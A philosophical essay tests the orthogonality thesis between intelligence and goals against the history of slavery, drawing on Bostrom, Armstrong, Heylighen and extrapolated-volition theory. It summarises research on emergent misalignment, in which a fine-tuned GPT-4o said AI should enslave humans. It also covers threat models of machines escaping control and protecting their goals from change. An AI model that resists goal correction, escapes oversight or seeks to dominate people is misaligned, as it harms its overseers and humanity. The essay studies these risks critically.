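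It is hard to believe that intelligence would rule out any goal we can measure, such as increasing the number of people who obey a machine's orders. But would the machine *value* being obeyed? Anscombe would ask what it saw in obedience, and if the only answer was that obedience increased a number, she might deny that it wanted anything. Bostrom could agree not to use the word "want", since that would not make the people taking the orders any better off.

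Armstrong also argues that if we could build intelligent machines, we could give them a very wide range of goals. We could copy the goals of any person, and some people have enjoyed watching torture. He goes further, noting that a person with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task. So we could join a capable program that wants to survive to a simple one that threatens to erase it unless the task gets done. In effect, Armstrong proposes building a master and a slave into one machine. He suggests that a humanlike program would soon adopt the task as its own goal, as hostages sometimes come to sympathise with their captors. The history of slavery gives us reason to doubt this, because enslaved people worked under threat for generations and still ran away.

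Even if we could build all these machines, some would be easier to build than others. Bostrom thought that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to give a machine than human values. Armstrong expects real designers to aim at a small part of the possible goals. He says the thesis is mainly a warning to them that intelligence will not give a machine good goals, so they must work to supply those goals.

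How likely such machines are depends on who builds them and how. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents our ignorance of a machine's goals with a randomly generated utility function, which is as likely to favour one outcome as another. This is a reasonable way to model ignorance, but it does not predict what developers will build, because they do not choose goals at random. Tarsney points out that the usual argument for danger from AI also depends on the premise that it is hard to give a machine the values we want, and he is not sure this premise is true.

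In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) separates what would help an agent reach its goals from what the agent is likely to do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Slaves would help with almost anything a person wants to do, from growing cotton to finding time for philosophy, yet most people today would refuse to own one. Whether a powerful machine would enslave us therefore depends on both how useful we were and how much it cared about us.

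### Which limits on values matter here

Philippa Foot could accept Bostrom's thesis. She thinks a man who loves mastery has a defect, but people with defects exist, and standards for human beings may not apply to machines. Korsgaard could accept it too, since a master can be irrational in her sense and still plan well. Smith's account of ideal agents also allows for agents that are far from ideal, such as sharks.

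The claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence is about which minds are possible, so a limit on values threatens it only if it restricts which values a mind can have. Anscombe's requirement does so if a final goal has to be something the mind sees as good. Davidson's principle of charity rules out minds that we could not interpret, but a paperclip maximiser would be easy to interpret, because everything it did would serve one purpose. Smith's abandoned argument that ideal reasoners would all agree might have mattered too, if minds became more like ideal reasoners as they became more intelligent. The finding that people in sixty societies approve of cooperation gives us some reason to expect similar values in other creatures that evolved in groups, or in machines that learned from us, but it does not rule out minds with other values.

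Moral realism alone does not refute any of the three claims. Even if it is a fact that slavery is wrong, an intelligent machine might never discover this, or might discover it and not care enough to act. Jefferson condemned slavery and still held most of his slaves until he died. To refute Bostrom, a realist would have to show that intelligence leads to moral knowledge, and that moral knowledge produces a motive strong enough to outweigh any other. Bostrom replies that a mind might be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty moral knowledge requires.

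Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* begins with one such realist view, that there are facts about what one should prefer and that species able to build civilisations across galaxies tend to discover them. Most intelligent beings would then have similar preferences. Dai allows for an occasional paperclip maximiser, so on this view a cruel mind would be unusual but possible.

Armstrong doubts that intelligence would push machines towards the same goals. If a cruel designer expected his machine to become kind as it became more intelligent, he would do everything he could to prevent it, and it would be surprising if he always failed. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry. He is less confident that designers could give machines every kind of goal, since some might be possible in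 theory but beyond any method we have.

### Whether a machine could think better of its goals

Some critics would say that a chess computer is not intelligent in the way that matters. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, describe an argument that superintelligent machines will escape our control and, since intelligence can go with any goal, may destroy us. They think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape our control, a machine would need *general* intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to think about one's own goals. Only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal, can go with any goal. A chess program can have a great deal of instrumental intelligence and still have no information about the world outside the board.

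Müller and Cannon say that a person brought up to value only counting sand could reflect on this and choose something else, and they see no reason why a generally intelligent machine could not do the same. Perhaps it could, but this would count against the orthogonality thesis only if reflection always led intelligent minds away from certain goals. When people reconsider a goal, they usually judge it by other things they care about. A planter who values both liberty and mastery may notice a conflict, but a machine with a single goal would have nothing else to judge it by.

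Bostrom argues that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would have a reason to protect that goal, since there would probably be fewer paperclips if the goal changed. He allows for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to become compassionate, or one that nobody will trade with until its goals change.

Müller and Cannon also doubt that a machine could be superintelligent without understanding people and their ethics. That is plausible, but understanding someone's ethics does not mean sharing them. Slave traders knew that parents would do almost anything to stay with their children and used this to control them.

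The researcher Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that goals and intelligence are neither independent nor tied together. One of her reasons is that a mind states its goals in terms of its picture of the world and may have to restate them when that picture changes. For example, someone who valued heat as a basic substance would have to decide what to value after learning that heat is the motion of particles. Similarly, John Townsend, who called a white man's colour a title of nobility, would have had to decide what he had been valuing if he had learned how gradually human ancestry varies and how many people whom the law called Black had mostly European ancestors. He might have given up his belief in caste, or decided that caste was whatever the law said it was. Taylor's point is a good reason to doubt that goals and intelligence vary freely, but greater knowledge can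 unsettle a value without determining what replaces it, and a cruel goal can survive being restated.

### Whether knowledge and values come together

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) goes further and denies that real intelligence can be separated from values. He argues that the two evolved together in living things. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its disgust is both an aversion and a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. Its eyes also pick out food and danger and mostly ignore the rest.

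Heylighen thinks any intelligence needs values to direct its attention. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60 possible games, or about 4 × 10^88, far too many for any computer to examine. The world outside chess offers even more possibilities. He concludes that a machine that judged everything by one utility function would be overwhelmed, and that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is therefore unrealistic.

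But chess programs also cope with 30^60 possible games, with the single aim of winning. They learn which positions are promising and ignore most of the rest. A slave trader's values also directed his attention to winds, prices and signs of revolt, so he learned more about all three. If Heylighen is right, intelligence needs values to help determine what is relevant, but those values need not be good.

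Heylighen makes a separate argument about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn to predict text that people have written, and their developers then train them further to give answers that people like. Heylighen thinks the models absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "morally wrong". He says that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

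A model trained only on Charleston newspapers of the 1850s might complete "Slavery is" with "a positive good". By Heylighen's reasoning, it would have learned the values of the people behind its training text, who in this case owned newspapers in a slave state. His argument therefore bears mainly on which goals are easy to give a machine. When machines learn from human writing, ordinary human values, including some bad ones, may be easier to instill than a goal such as making paperclips. Bostrom expected the opposite in 2012. Heylighen argues mainly from how models work, but he also cites studies in which recent models handled moral dilemmas well. Reasoning well about a dilemma is different from having good values, and other researchers have tried to find out what models prefer.

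### What trained models have shown

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The larger models generally chose more consistently, with fewer circular preferences like Maurice's, so a utility function described their choices better. The researchers then worked out how the models traded some lives against others. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. OpenAI presumably never intended this. GPT-4o resembles the partial master in giving people's welfare unequal weight, although a slaveholder would have favoured different people.

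We should be careful about calling these preferences values. The researchers made the models choose between two outcomes, which may have produced preferences that would not appear if the models could call the outcomes equal. Small changes of wording can also change a model's answers. And consistent choices do not show whether a model values something for its own sake, just as they did not for the planter. The more capable models also tended to have similar preferences, but they had learned from much the same writing and received similar training afterwards, so we would expect some agreement even if intelligent minds did not discover the same truth.

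Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model to do one bad thing can change its behavior much more widely. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for programming help with insecure code, without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about a fifth of its answers were malicious or otherwise alarming, and it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the training did not have this effect.

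The comparison with the security class suggests that the model learned something more general than how to write bad code. It may have learned to act like someone who would secretly harm a person asking for help. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, later supported this. They identified a pattern of activity inside the model they associated with toxic characters, and they could make bad answers more or less common by strengthening or weakening it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's good behaviour.

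These experiments count against the claim that every goal is equally easy to build, because the researchers could not train one vice into the model without getting others. They also count against Heylighen's confidence that a model will not produce unethical answers that are rare in human writing. The altered GPT-4o was trained on the same writing as the original, and a little extra training made it recommend slavery. Still, it answered normally most of the time, so we should not conclude that it had come to value mastery.

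Thorstad offers more reassuring evidence. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's account of what it would do is weaker evidence than what it does when someone gives it a task and the means to carry it out.

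All these results are about a few kinds of system that companies trained in similar ways on human writing. They are evidence about which values such training tends to produce, but not about whether someone could build a paperclip maximiser by another method. Even if nobody ever builds one, doing so may have been possible.

### Extrapolating a slaveholder's values

If intelligence does not guarantee good values, designers have to decide which values a machine should have. They could give it their own values, but those may be wrong. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines the ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligent machine. They might have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle, and later generations would have had to live with the result.

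The proposed solution, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to work out what people would want under better conditions. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator has only lemonade, you might bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew. Yudkowsky would extend a person's present values by working out what they would want if they knew more facts, considered more arguments, and had more self-knowledge and perhaps more self-control. On this theory, "right" refers to whatever this process would lead us to want, starting from the minds we have now. A pill that made us want to murder children would not make murder right, because "right" would still refer to the result for our present minds.

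This is a form of idealisation, so, like other forms, it would change the mistaken master but perhaps not the partial one. The extra self-control might make some masters worse. Sophia Auld had to suppress her kindness to keep Frederick Douglass from reading, and a young planter might wish he could whip people without flinching. Arbital acknowledges that someone has to decide which parts of a person should control the others.

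The result for a whole society would depend on whose values the machine included. If the designers had extrapolated only the values of South Carolina's voters in 1837, they would have left out the enslaved majority. If they had included everyone, masters and slaves might still have disagreed after extrapolation. Yudkowsky's proposal for AI, *coherent extrapolated volition*, relies on wishes that agree after extrapolation. A machine that acted only on those wishes might have done nothing about slavery, which would have benefited the masters.

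Arbital admits that some minds would never accept the result. A paperclip maximiser could understand exactly what we mean by "right" and go on making paperclips without having made any mistake. On this theory, a moral claim can be true even if it does not persuade every intelligent mind.

Dai worries about what would happen if designers chose the wrong theory of morality. They might assume that there are no moral facts and build a machine that extrapolates people's values from whatever those people want. If those people wanted their own race to rank above others, the machine might keep and promote that value. If there are moral facts after all, the machine would be promoting something wrong, even though it did what its designers intended.

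Armstrong, who was developing a method for combining a person's preferences, suggested that Dai could protect himself by working out what would convince him that moral realism was true. The machine could then include his wish to follow the moral facts if it found that evidence. But Armstrong would not let this wish override all others, because he wanted an accurate picture of what a person cares about and did not think Dai cared about moral truth that much.

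Whether that would be enough for a slaveholder depends on how much he cares about doing right. The dominating master values slavery at 12 and machines at 10. Suppose the machine discovers that slavery is wrong, and that he dislikes acting wrongly with a strength of 1. Slavery falls to 11, and he keeps his slaves. If the strength is 3, slavery falls to 9, and he switches to machines. Armstrong's method would represent both men accurately, but Dai wanted protection from masters like the first one. Armstrong said that Dai could ask for moral truth to take priority, but someone would have to build that rule into the process from the start, and a master who did not care about moral truth would have no reason to ask for it.

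Armstrong also found it strange that moral realism could be true and still fail to convince everyone. Dai's fear makes sense only if this is possible, since otherwise an intelligent enough machine would correct itself.

### Whether future people will agree about the good

If everyone eventually came to agree on what is good, it would matter less whose values a machine started with. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would come to hold the *correct* view and be motivated to act on it. MacAskill also thinks that abolition depended partly on luck.

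People already agree that health and wealth are valuable, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of both, they may disagree about what to do with them. People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government, the Mormon church's president reported a revelation and the church gave up polygamy. Few people have thought about their values for long, and small differences may grow as they think further, just as two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

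The end of slavery is a common reason for optimism about moral progress. Forethought replies that history shaped our values, so we naturally approve of where it led. The trend might also depend on conditions that will change, such as an economy that needs free workers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a moral realist should not expect people to act on the moral truth, because it might be so strange that most would not want to. People may avoid learning inconvenient moral truths if moral beliefs always motivate action, or learn them and carry on as before if they don't. An anti-realist has even less reason to expect agreement, since people would start from different values and also disagree about how to improve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargaining, in which groups with different values each get much of what they want. That would help only those with something to bargain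 with. Southern and Northern politicians struck several bargains over slavery before the Civil War without including the enslaved in any of them.

This pessimism is easier to accept because MacAskill and Moorhouse set such a high standard. They want people to agree closely enough to bring about one of the best possible futures, including on questions such as which experiences are most worth having. People could disagree about all of that and still agree that nobody should own anyone else. The comparison with walkers also assumes that reflection has no particular direction, which is part of what realists and anti-realists dispute.

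The two writers' most worrying point is that someone might in future design digital minds that never complain and truly enjoy serving, even if their servitude is wrong. Movements against slavery and other injustices succeeded partly because the victims spoke, protested and fought. Joshua Cohen argued that slavery is hard to maintain because slaves resist it, but these minds would not resist. Aristotle's natural slaves never existed, but a company might now try to make something like them. The partial master would happily buy such a mind, but the dominating master might not, because it would have no will of its own for him to overrule.
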